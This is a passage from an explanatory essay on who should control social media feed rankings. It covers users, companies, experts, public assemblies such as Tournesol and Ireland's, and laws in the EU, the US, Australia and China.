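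The researchers also compared the order of posts in 188 re-ranked feeds with X's order. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, the average score was 0.06. They conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see, but this conclusion is too strong, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a score near 0. The low score does show that the sliders changed the order of posts a great deal.

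People may recognise a feed without being glad to have it. Each person used the controls in a single session, so the experiments don't show whether people would keep using such a feed or approve of it on reflection. The sliders rearranged posts that X's system had already selected, so someone who wanted posts about protecting nature could move them up only if X had selected some.

### Taking a profile to another recommender

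A new recommender has no data on Ana's tastes, which gives her a reason to stay with the old one. Letting her take her profile with her seems to solve this. Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulation in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, with a surprising result.

They based their simulated users on real records of films, books and video games. Everyone began with a general recommender but could move to a specialist one that offered only one genre (romance films, fantasy and paranormal books, or platform games). Users moved when their recommendations matched their tastes badly and the other recommender offered a better match. The researchers tested four rules for what happens to a user's profile after a move. The table shows the results for fans of platform games when the software used an algorithm that finds similar items. It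 gives how much better the recommendations suited these fans than when there was only the general recommender.

| Rule | New recommender gets the profile | Old recommender keeps it | Gain for fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-specific | No | Yes | 192.2% |
| Cold start | No | No | 192.2% |
| User ownership | Yes | No | 28.2% |
| Universal profile | Yes | Yes | 22.2% |

Fans gained much more without profile transfer. Two other algorithms showed a similar pattern with smaller gains, of 47% to 57% without the transfer and 25% to 30% with it. Buhayh and colleagues suggest that people who tried the specialist recommender out of curiosity brought records of unrelated tastes, which made its predictions worse for the fans it was meant to serve.

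The pattern was less clear for films and books. Fantasy readers gained only 1% to 7% under any rule, perhaps because the general recommender already showed them plenty of fantasy. Fans of the specialist genre did better in 35 of the 36 combinations of data, algorithm and rule. Other users did slightly worse in most of them, although the largest loss was 26.4%. Fans therefore benefited more consistently from having a choice of recommenders than from being able to take their profile with them.

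The simulation makes choosing a recommender look easy, because its users notice when another one suits them better and switch to it. It also measures only how well items match people's tastes, so it can't show whether someone who likes angry clips would be better off with a recommender that specialises in them.

The argument from autonomy supports user ownership more than any other option, but user ownership didn't produce the best recommendations. Users may still have a right to move their data, because a right to decide doesn't depend on getting the best result. Buhayh and colleagues themselves support letting people transfer and delete their data, and suggest that specialist recommenders be selective about which imported records they use.

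### People who never choose

Many users leave settings as they find them. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) examined documents from American lawsuits against TikTok and Meta. According to an expert for the people suing TikTok, 77% to 91% of users had a daily screen-time reminder between January 2024 and January 2025, after TikTok turned it on for everyone. Users had to turn on screen-time breaks and sleep reminders themselves, and only about 1.5% used the breaks and 0.7% to 1.8% used the sleep reminders.

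These tools limit time on the app and don't change its ranking, so they are only indirect evidence about feeds. People may also find a daily reminder more useful than a sleep reminder. But lack of interest can't easily explain such low figures, because between 20% and 59% of users told TikTok they wanted more tools for managing their time. Only 37% knew about the existing tools, and another expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to change the settings.

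More people may use controls over content. TikTok reported that about 2.6 million users in the European Union had filtered words or hashtags by March 2025. Chapman and Steinberg point out that this number alone doesn't show whether the filters work.

Someone who keeps the default may be content with it, but they can only accept it if they know there is an alternative. The 63% of TikTok users who hadn't heard of its time-management tools therefore hadn't accepted the default. A user's choice of an alternative also has to persist. Bits of Freedom's *We filed a complaint against Meta* (2025) objected that people could choose a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram but couldn't make it their default. A Dutch court later ordered Meta to preserve that choice for Dutch users.

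If 2% of a platform's users adjust their rankings, the company still decides for the other 98%. Giving everyone excellent controls would respect the right of those who want to choose, but it wouldn't justify the default that everyone else gets.

A platform could instead make everyone choose a feed when they join. This would reach people who never open the settings, but the company would still write the options and their descriptions. A new user may also not know enough to compare them. Middleware could make this easier by letting people choose an organisation they trust, such as a library or a newspaper, to handle the details, though they would still need a way to find out if that trust was misplaced.

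### Children

The first premise of the argument from autonomy applies to people who can judge their own interests reasonably well. According to the documents quoted by Chapman and Steinberg, TikTok's staff wrote that minors lacked the self-control to limit their screen time voluntarily. A company that believes this can't justify a harmful default by pointing out that children were free to change it.

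Children's ability to choose also develops gradually and depends on the decision. A 15-year-old can decide to see more football and less cooking, but may need more protection from a feed that keeps them awake until 3 a.m. Parents can make some of these decisions, but few use the tools that platforms give them. Parents can also choose badly for a child, for instance by filtering out everything about being gay when their son needs someone to talk to.

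The company also influences how much any control can achieve. TikTok's leaders were willing to let its screen-time tools cut minors' and heavy users' time on the app by about 5%. For a teenager who used TikTok for four hours a day, that would be 12 minutes less a day. A tool limited in this way may make families think they are in charge while leaving most of the problem in place.

### Choices that affect other people

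Ben's right to choose his own feed is weaker where his choice harms someone else, because the second premise no longer holds. A teacher who receives threats because of a false accusation in a video never agreed to let Ben's settings determine how widely the video spreads. A platform can exclude such videos from everyone's recommendations and still let Ben choose among the rest.

Smaller effects are harder to deal with. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can move the values in their feeds from what is typical of the population, so that nobody can completely remove a competing value from their feed. This limit would restrict thousands of harmless choices as well as harmful ones, and somebody other than the user would have to set it.

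Offering users a calmer ranking may also do less good than the experiments on polarisation suggest. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge assigned its rankings at random, so they reached people who would not have asked for them. When people choose for themselves, the users who turn up constructiveness may already be the least hostile, while Ben turns it down.

Individual settings also can't solve the problem of the town where everyone watches angry clips, because no resident can use them to remove the clips from everyone else's feeds.

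## Companies, the public and the state as decision-makers

Taking the angry clips out of a whole town's feeds requires a rule for everyone. Someone has to make that rule and set the default ranking, which many users never change. Companies now make most of these decisions, but professionals, the public and governments also claim a say. Companies base their claim on owning the platforms, professionals on their knowledge, the public on living with the results, and governments on their mandate from voters.

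### What companies claim

A company can argue that it should decide what its platform recommends because it built the platform, pays for the computers and bears the loss if nobody uses it. Similarly, a bookshop owner decides which books go in the window, and customers who dislike the choice can shop elsewhere. On this view, competition makes supervision unnecessary, because a company that ranks badly will lose its users to one that ranks better.

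Companies also claim the freedom newspaper editors have to decide which stories to feature without government permission. If officials could dictate what a feed promotes, they could bury criticism of themselves. This argument applies even to companies that rank content badly, since bad editors are also entitled to freedom from government control.

The second claim has considerable support in American law. In 2021 Texas barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint the posts expressed, and Florida barred platforms from demoting posts by or about political candidates. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024).

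The Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had looked mainly at the best-known feeds and had not asked what else the laws covered, such as direct messages. Five of the nine justices also explained how the First Amendment applies to those feeds. Justice Elena Kagan compared platforms to newspaper editors and parade organisers, who create something of their own by choosing among other people's messages. When Facebook or YouTube uses its content standards to select and order posts, she wrote, it makes expressive choices that the Constitution protects. Texas could not override those choices merely to get a different balance of opinion.

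Kagan added in a footnote that the Court did not address feeds that respond solely to what users do online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the opinion, explained why such feeds might be different. An algorithm that removes posts its owners dislike carries out a human decision, but one that shows people whatever they will probably click on may not. She also asked whether foreign control of a platform matters, and whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide what is hateful.

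Lawyers therefore disagree about how much the ruling protects. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) argues that it protects little beyond a platform's enforcement of its own content rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sees a broader right to curate but agrees that the Court did not decide whether feeds based only on users' behaviour are protected.

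While this question remains open, a company that defends its feed by saying it only gives people what they want weakens its claim to be an editor. A company that deliberately promotes reliable news has a stronger claim, but it can no longer blame its users for the result. The ruling also limits only what American governments may do. Even if a company has a legal right to run its feed as it likes, people can still think that someone else should run it.

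### Market power and hidden decisions

The comparison with a bookshop is weaker when customers can't easily leave. Suppose Ana has 50 friends on a platform and values the company of each at 1. A rival's feed is worth 20 more to her, but only five of her friends use it. If she moves alone, she gains 20 and loses 45, so she stays. If all her friends moved with her, she would gain 20 and lose nothing. Her staying therefore doesn't show that she accepts the ranking.

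Competition can force a large platform to change its ranking without giving it a reason to make the ranking better for users. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta held an illegal monopoly, partly because Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. That kind of competition rewards whichever feed keeps people longest, and longer sessions can leave them worse off.

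Owners also have their own interests. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, was angry that his post about the Super Bowl had attracted fewer views than President Biden's, and that engineers then multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. A newspaper owner can also demand a flattering front page, but every reader sees the same page and can judge it. Twitter users who suddenly saw more of Musk couldn't tell whether people like them enjoyed his posts or the company had intervened.

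The Mozilla Foundation's *Towards Responsible Recommending* (2022) proposes ways to expose such decisions. Platforms would publish their criteria for lowering posts, report how much they lower, commission audits and give independent researchers access to data. This would satisfy people who object only to the secrecy, but not those who think one man shouldn't have such power over public debate, because he could still use it openly.

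### Experts and professional codes

Journalists, librarians and doctors can argue that they know things users and executives don't, and that they work under codes that put other people's interests first. Under the American Library Association's code, for example, librarians should not let personal beliefs interfere with fair access to information. Editors at the BBC already use professional judgement to approve recommenders before the public sees them.

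Expert knowledge is a good reason to trust someone on some questions but not others. An epidemiologist can estimate how many measles cases a false video might cause, but she can't determine from her training how much enjoyment viewers should give up to prevent one. A journalist can show that the account behind the political clip has a poor record, but not how far that record should count against Ben's approval.

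A code also protects the public only if someone enforces it. A British doctor who seriously breaks the profession's rules can lose the right to practise. Engineers who build systems to rank posts don't need a licence, so nobody can bar them from the work by revoking one. Britain's Independent Press Standards Organisation can order its member newspapers to print corrections, but membership is voluntary, and The Guardian and the Financial Times have not joined.

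Meta has given some binding power to its Oversight Board, a group of experts that includes lawyers, journalists and academics. The Board began hearing cases in 2020. It can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta has promised to obey unless doing so would break the law. The Board's advice on general policy isn't binding. Its orders cover whether a post can stay up, not how high it ranks, so a restored post could still rank too low for anyone to see. Users can't vote out members who judge badly.

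### Asking the public

People who live with the effects of a decision have a claim to take part in it, even if they are not experts. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to recommender systems. Usually the designers think of a change, test it on old data, perhaps show it to a few people, and then run an A/B test. Users influence the result only through their reactions to the change, and other people choose how to measure those reactions.

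Participatory design gives users and creators a say in decisions about a recommender from the start. It began with Scandinavian trade unions that wanted workers to influence workplace technology. A team of users, creators and designers first asks what people need and whether a recommender is the right way to meet those needs. The team then chooses the data, ranking criteria and measures of success, evaluates the system, and keeps reviewing it after launch.

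Participation can give people very different amounts of power. In what Ekstrand and colleagues call consultation, designers ask for opinions and then decide. In co-production, the other participants have an equal say in the goals and in whether to launch. Most of this work has yet to be done, and Ekstrand and colleagues expect it to start with small systems. Existing projects have often stopped at interviews. For example, employees of the lending charity Kiva were asked what fair recommendations would be, which gave designers better ideas but didn't give the employees a vote.

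*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes a project that came closer to sharing power. A Pittsburgh charity had to choose which organisations would receive donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible deliveries, and software built a model of each person's priorities. For each new donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by giving more points for higher places. The participants' judgements directly determined the recommendations, though only for one local service.

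A citizens' assembly can consider larger questions. Organisers invite people at random, then select members from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and similar respects. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations. In Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018, which had 99 members and a chair, 64% of those voting favoured allowing abortion for any reason. The recommendation was not binding, but parliament later called a referendum, in which 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban. In Canada, assemblies on democratic expression have advised the government on regulating platforms, but they had no power over any platform's feed.

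Meta has run similar exercises, which it calls community forums. In 2022 it asked about 250 people in five countries what it should do about misleading posts on climate change. It then worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a forum about bullying in virtual reality, with more than 6,000 people from 32 countries. Participants answered a survey, read arguments for and against proposals, discussed them in small online groups, questioned experts and answered the survey again. A comparison group took the surveys without the discussions, which helped researchers see what deliberation had changed. Meta chose the subject and kept the final decision.

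From 2009, Facebook promised to follow the result of user votes on its site policies if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88% opposed changes that included abolishing these votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so the result would have been binding only if some 300 million had voted. Because that threshold was unreachable, Facebook was as free to make the changes as if it had only promised to listen, and it made them.

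Tournesol, a non-profit project with roots in Switzerland, asks volunteers to compare two YouTube videos by moving a slider towards the one they think people should see more often. Volunteers can also compare the videos on qualities such as reliability and clarity. Software turns each person's comparisons into scores, much as chess ratings come from wins and losses, and corrects for differences in how people use the slider. It gives more influence to accounts that probably belong to real people, such as those with email addresses from trusted institutions.

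Tournesol then combines the volunteers' scores in a way that limits each person's influence. In a simplified version with equally trusted volunteers, the combined score is the number m that makes this total as small as possible:

**m²/(2L) + Σ |m − volunteer's score|**

The first part pulls m towards zero, so a few enthusiasts can't give a video a very high score. The second pulls it towards the middle of the volunteers' scores. L is the furthest one extra volunteer can move the combined score. If L is 5 and a single volunteer scores a video at 50, the combined score is 5, and a second volunteer who agrees raises it to 10. If nine volunteers give a video 10 and an attacker gives it −100, the combined score stays at 10, while an ordinary average would fall to −1.

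Tournesol shows the resulting public ranking of videos on its website and, through a browser extension, on YouTube's home page. YouTube has no duty to use it. Users who install the extension choose to follow the volunteers' judgement, while everyone else keeps YouTube's ranking.

### Selection, scope and manipulation

Tournesol relies on volunteers, and people who spend an evening comparing videos probably care more about educational ones than most viewers do. Random selection reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the people invited can refuse. A random sample can also miss small groups by chance. If 2% of a population speaks a minority language, a random group of 99 people has about a 14% chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places for small groups, but then they have to decide which groups get them.

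It is also unclear which public should decide. Ireland's assembly advised a parliament about one country's constitution, but a feed may serve people in a hundred countries. Its largest national groups could outvote the people who suffer most from a bad decision. Asking each country separately would protect these people better, but posts and their effects cross borders.

The sponsor of the process can limit it by choosing the question. Meta's forum on virtual reality, for example, had no say in how much weight Instagram should give to viewing time. Ekstrand and colleagues mention critics of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people superficially and then uses their presence to make its own decision look democratic. A sponsor can reduce suspicion of this by letting members add questions and by promising in advance either to follow the result or to explain publicly why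 it didn't.

The two approaches are vulnerable to different kinds of manipulation. Outsiders can't easily pack a randomly chosen assembly, but organisers can slant it through the experts and briefing papers they choose. Anyone can join Tournesol, so its greater danger is an attacker with many accounts. Limiting each account's influence works only if the attacker can't get many accounts that the system trusts. Assemblies meet for only a few weekends, so they can set general aims for a feed but can't judge its posts one by one.

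### Laws that require disclosure or choice

A government can claim that voters chose it and can remove it, and that only a government can force a company to protect people who never agreed to the company's terms. But officials also care what voters see about them. A law that makes a company explain its ranking gives officials much less power over public debate than one that tells the company what to promote.

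| Law or plan | Main requirement | What the state decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 27 | Explain the main ranking criteria | What companies must disclose |
| EU, Article 38 | Offer a feed without profiling | That users have an alternative |
| EU, Articles 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce serious risks | Whether a company has done enough |
| Australia's 2026 plan | Offer a feed without algorithmic recommendations | That users have an alternative, and possibly the default |
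| California and New York | Get parental consent for minors' personalised feeds | Which feed minors get without consent |
| China's 2022 rules | Promote officially approved values, among other duties | What should rank higher |

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to state in plain language the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some count more than others. A platform that offers several rankings must let users switch between them easily from where the recommendations appear. Article 38 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

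These articles leave the ranking to the company. The version without profiling could show everyone the most-watched videos first rather than list them chronologically, so the political clip might still come first for Ana.

Some enforcement of these rules has come through settlement and private lawsuits. In June 2025 the European Commission accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, including some on the transparency of its recommender. The Dutch ruling that Meta must remember a user's choice of feed came from a campaign group's lawsuit. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not for how X ranked posts.

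The Commission has gone further in using the rules on risk. In November 2026 it announced, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, that TikTok's feed could draw people into "rabbit holes", where the more they watched videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more such videos they received. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission faulted both TikTok's assessment of this risk, under Article 34, and its efforts to reduce it, under Article 35. The Commission had already criticised TikTok's addictive design in February and its protection of minors in July. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported a July finding against the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram too.

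Preliminary findings don't force a company to change anything, and TikTok can answer them before the Commission decides. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counted this as the fifth such finding against TikTok and noted that far-reaching consequences had not yet followed.

If the Commission eventually makes TikTok break up long runs of sad videos, it will affect which videos rank lower without naming any to promote. Protecting people's health is a strong reason to do this, and the concern is more with repetition than with any opinion. But Article 34 also covers risks to "civic discourse", which is much vaguer. A future Commission might treat an unpopular movement as such a risk, so courts would need to check what evidence it had.

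In 2026, Australia's government announced a plan, under the slogan "my feed, my way", to make platforms offer a simpler feed of posts from friends, family and pages that people follow. According to eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), users could opt out of the algorithm. Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026) instead describes a chronological default, with the algorithm available to those who opt in.

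Which feed is the default could matter more than the right to choose. Suppose 60 of every 100 users never touch the setting, 30 want the algorithm and 10 want the simpler feed. Then 10 get the simpler feed if the algorithm is the default, and 70 get it if the simpler feed is the default. eNCA cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations. A government that changes the default therefore has to defend that choice too, because many people who would not have asked for the simpler feed would get it.

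### Feeds for minors

California's law on "addictive feeds", SB 976, bars platforms from giving minors feeds personalised using their past behaviour unless a parent consents. New York's SAFE for Kids Act has a similar rule, due to take effect on 25 January 2027. *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026) explains that feeds of accounts a child follows and results for a child's searches can fall outside the restriction. Both laws limit one method of ranking, which parents can permit, without setting which topics should rank higher.

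The case rests on children's limited ability to protect themselves. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, described the aim as "reclaiming childhood" (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). But the state can't apply a rule only to children without finding out who is an adult, so adults also have to prove their age to keep a personalised feed. New York requires platforms to offer a method that doesn't need government identification, and it limits how they use the information. NetChoice argues in a lawsuit filed on 23 November 2026 that adults would still face barriers to speech.

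Courts have so far allowed California's feed rules. In an earlier appeal, judges let them take effect but blocked a rule that allowed parents to hide the number of likes (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*). The California Attorney General welcomed that decision in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025). Meta, TikTok and YouTube then brought their own challenges. On 5 August, US district judge Edward Davila refused to block the rules (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

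Davila took up the question *Moody* had left open. He accepted that a decision to ban posts about self-harm can express a moral view, but thought personalisation was different. He reasoned that a platform promotes cat videos because it predicts a user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that he called such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

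A feed's designers chose to count what users watch and ignore whether they regret it, so the feed does not exactly reflect its users. Davila's conclusion can still hold, since not every choice that involves values is speech. A café that puts cakes by the till has put profit ahead of its customers' health, but it hasn't expressed an opinion. The harder problem is that real feeds mix predictions with editorial rules. Kagan described the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube as products of both, so a higher court could decide that the mixture deserves protection.

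The companies have appealed, and Davila refused to suspend the rules in the meantime, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, bases another objection on teenagers' own right to receive what other people say, since recommendations help them find it. A gay teenager whose parents refuse consent could lose an easy way to find people like himself. He could still search, but he would have to know what to look for. California has meanwhile gone further, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing a law that bars companies from offering teenagers personalised accounts with addictive features, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

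### Laws that say what should rank higher

Since March 2022, Chinese regulations have governed what recommendation algorithms promote. Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that supports the state's aims. Article 11 requires them to display content that fits mainstream values prominently, such as on home pages, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows.

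The same regulations forbid providers to use algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. Providers must also let people switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels that describe their interests, so a user in China may have more formal control over profiling than many Americans. But switching off personalisation doesn't remove approved content from the home page, and users can't vote out the officials who approve it.

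Democracies also favour some content. Britain's Media Act 2024 requires makers of smart televisions to give suitable prominence to services such as BBC iPlayer and ITVX. The broadcasters it promotes have public duties but remain free to criticise the government. Texas was closer to directing opinion, because it wanted a different balance of political views. A useful test is whether a government could use the rule to help itself. A duty to display several independent broadcasters gives ministers little opportunity to do so, far less than a duty to promote approved values would.

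### Dividing authority by type of question

No single group has a good claim to make every decision about a feed, so one proposal is to divide the decisions among several. Ana and Ben would choose among topics and styles, because they know their own tastes. Experts would judge whether sources are reliable and estimate the effects of a ranking. A representative assembly would advise on how much enjoyment people should give up for calmer politics. Legislatures would set minimum protections for children and other people at risk, and courts would check that officials didn't abuse those protections. The company would build the system and compete on how well it works. Each group would decide what it knows best or has the best right to decide, and none could control the whole feed.

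These decisions are difficult to separate because they all feed into one ranking. The score described earlier gives endorsement a weight of s and splits the rest between source rating and effect on others. Ben wants s to be 1, which puts the clip first. If an assembly decides that nobody may set s above 0.6, the clip scores 0.54 and the hobby video 0.56, so the assembly has in effect chosen his first item. If experts then raise the clip's source rating from 0.2 to 0.4, its score rises to 0.58 and it comes first again. The experts decided only a factual matter and Ben chose only for his own feed, but neither can know the resulting ranking without knowing what the others decided.

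People will also disagree about which type of question they are facing, and whoever classifies the question decides who gets to answer it. For example, the definition of "moral outrage" can determine whether a justified protest ranks lower, even though it sounds like a matter for researchers. A written division of powers could let people challenge the classification, as courts settle disputes between national and local governments, but both companies and governments would have to obey the body that ruled on these challenges.

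Shared authority can also make it easier to avoid blame. If a harmful video spreads, the company can blame the assembly's aims, the experts can say they only supplied ratings, and the regulator can say the company chose the weights. Publishing who set each number, and when, would help outsiders work out who was responsible.

Some decisions also can't wait for the right body. If a false rumour about a stabbing starts to spread, the company has to decide within minutes whether to rank it lower. Lawmakers could allow a temporary decision and require an independent review within days. The review could restore the ranking of posts that the company was wrong to lower, but by then few people might still be looking for them. If the company was wrong not to lower the rumour, a crowd may already have acted on it.
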